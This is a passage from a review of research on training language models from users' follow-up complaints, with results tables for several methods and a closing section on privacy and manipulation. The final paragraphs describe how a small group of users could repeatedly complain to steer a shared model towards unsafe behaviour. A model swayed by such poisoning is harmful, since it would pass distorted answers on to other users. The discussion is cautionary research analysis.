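| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original responses labelled good or bad, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random prompts, new responses | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that led to complaints, new responses | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same prompts, responses using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

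Using the user's complaint gave the best scores on the short MT-Bench questions, but much worse scores than ignoring it on the detailed WildBench questions. With LMSYS conversations, using the complaint helped only one of the two models on MT-Bench and again hurt both on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since that model's responses to random prompts also helped it a great deal.

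Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following clear instructions. Suppose a user asks for a three-sentence summary, gets it, and then asks for two sentences instead. The revised summary has two sentences, but the training example pairs it with the original prompt, which asked for three. A model trained on many such examples would learn to ignore the number in the prompt.

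Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that feedback is a weak signal. They argue that AI judges often miss the problems that feedback fixed. They tested this on 2,000 responses with planted faults, such as a database command that would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones, and on 1,000 real complaints that had passed an AI filter. The filter, which kept 47.9% of the feedback, removed complaints that applied only to one user, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

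Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each response twice, once with the feedback and once without it. One AI judge was given what needed fixing and assessed whether each revision had fixed it. Another compared the two revisions without access to the feedback. The last column covers only the cases where feedback was needed to fix the fault.

| Faults and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the fixed version |
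|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results on planted faults are good evidence that feedback helps and that judges can miss the improvement. People who checked the AI judge's verdicts on whether a fault had been fixed agreed with it well on planted faults (κ of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the figures for real users are much less certain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions, not models trained on them, so their results don't explain why training on complaints lowered WildBench scores. They do show that a developer shouldn't rely on an AI judge to decide whether a revision is better if the judge hasn't seen the complaint.

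Jin and colleagues got better training results by turning each complaint into a pair of responses. A Llama model with eight billion parameters revised its original response using the user's message. The researchers used a reward model to remove low-quality examples, including revisions that scored lower than the original, and then used DPO to train the Llama model to prefer the remaining revisions to the originals. The Llama model also received a short description of the user's preferences, which an AI had written from their past conversations.

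The first column of scores in the next table shows how often an AI judge, standing in for the user, preferred the model's responses to the original ChatGPT responses.

| Training | Judged for the user | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New responses, ignoring the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Revisions using the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

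Ten people who compared responses also preferred the final model to the original 72.6% of the time. Most of the gain on the two standard tests came without using the follow-up message, which added only 0.5 and 1.2 points. The message mattered more when the judge considered what the particular user wanted. An ordinary reward model largely decided which user complaints to learn from, and this filtering was essential. Without it, the gains shrank from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the user-based test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard ones.

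Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama, so the users' complaints were about text that Llama didn't write. A complaint such as "No, shorter" may make no sense if Llama's response was already short.

### Learning from the next message without a reward model

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the classifier and the revision. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its response if it had known what the user would say next. For word $y_i$ in a response to conversation $x$, followed by user message $o$, the training signal is

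$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response up to that word. Training makes words with a positive $A_i$ more likely and words with a negative one less likely.

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies that they wanted only yes or no. The model then recomputes the probability of each word in its answer with that reply in the prompt. If a word after "YES" had a probability of 0.4 before and 0.1 now, its signal is $\log(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$, so training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES". If the user had asked an unrelated question instead, the probabilities would barely change and the model would learn almost nothing. This makes it less important to separate feedback from new requests beforehand.

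The researchers call this learning in hindsight, but the hindsight extends only to the user's next message. A user may thank the model for summary C before the summary causes them to miss the deadline.

The training data contained about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures, including from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains on those two tests were about half as large, and the score on hard technical prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts. The method works best when the model can already infer what a complaint implies, because the model effectively supplies its own training signal.

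The model also adapted quickly to individuals. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, it beat its original version more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon reversed its behaviour. Real users would give less consistent feedback, and some would have reasons to mislead the model.

### Privacy, consent and manipulation

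Follow-up messages are useful because they contain the details of someone's problem, which also makes them sensitive. A user who agrees to share a conversation may have included a meeting note that names colleagues who did not agree. On compar:IA, Termignon and colleagues use an AI model to look for personal data and leave any conversation that contains it out of the public datasets, which excludes about 5% of conversations. They remove the whole conversation rather than just the sensitive words because the software might miss some, or the remaining text might still identify the person.

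WildChat openly offered people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations. Liu and colleagues still warn that models trained on such data could leak private information. Methods that adapt to individuals raise a further privacy concern. Jin and colleagues use descriptions that summarise a person's preferences across many conversations, which that person may not expect anyone to combine.

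Protecting privacy can also make the data easier to manipulate. Because compar:IA has no accounts, it is harder to tell whether a hundred votes came from a hundred people or from one person with a stake in the result. Requiring accounts would help detect this, but would involve collecting more information about voters and would probably discourage some of them.

Follow-up messages give manipulators more control than votes do, because manipulators can use them to specify the behaviour they want. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. A manipulator mostly changes their own assistant if the developer trains a separate version for each user, but if everyone shares one model, repeated complaints from a small group could change the answers other people get.
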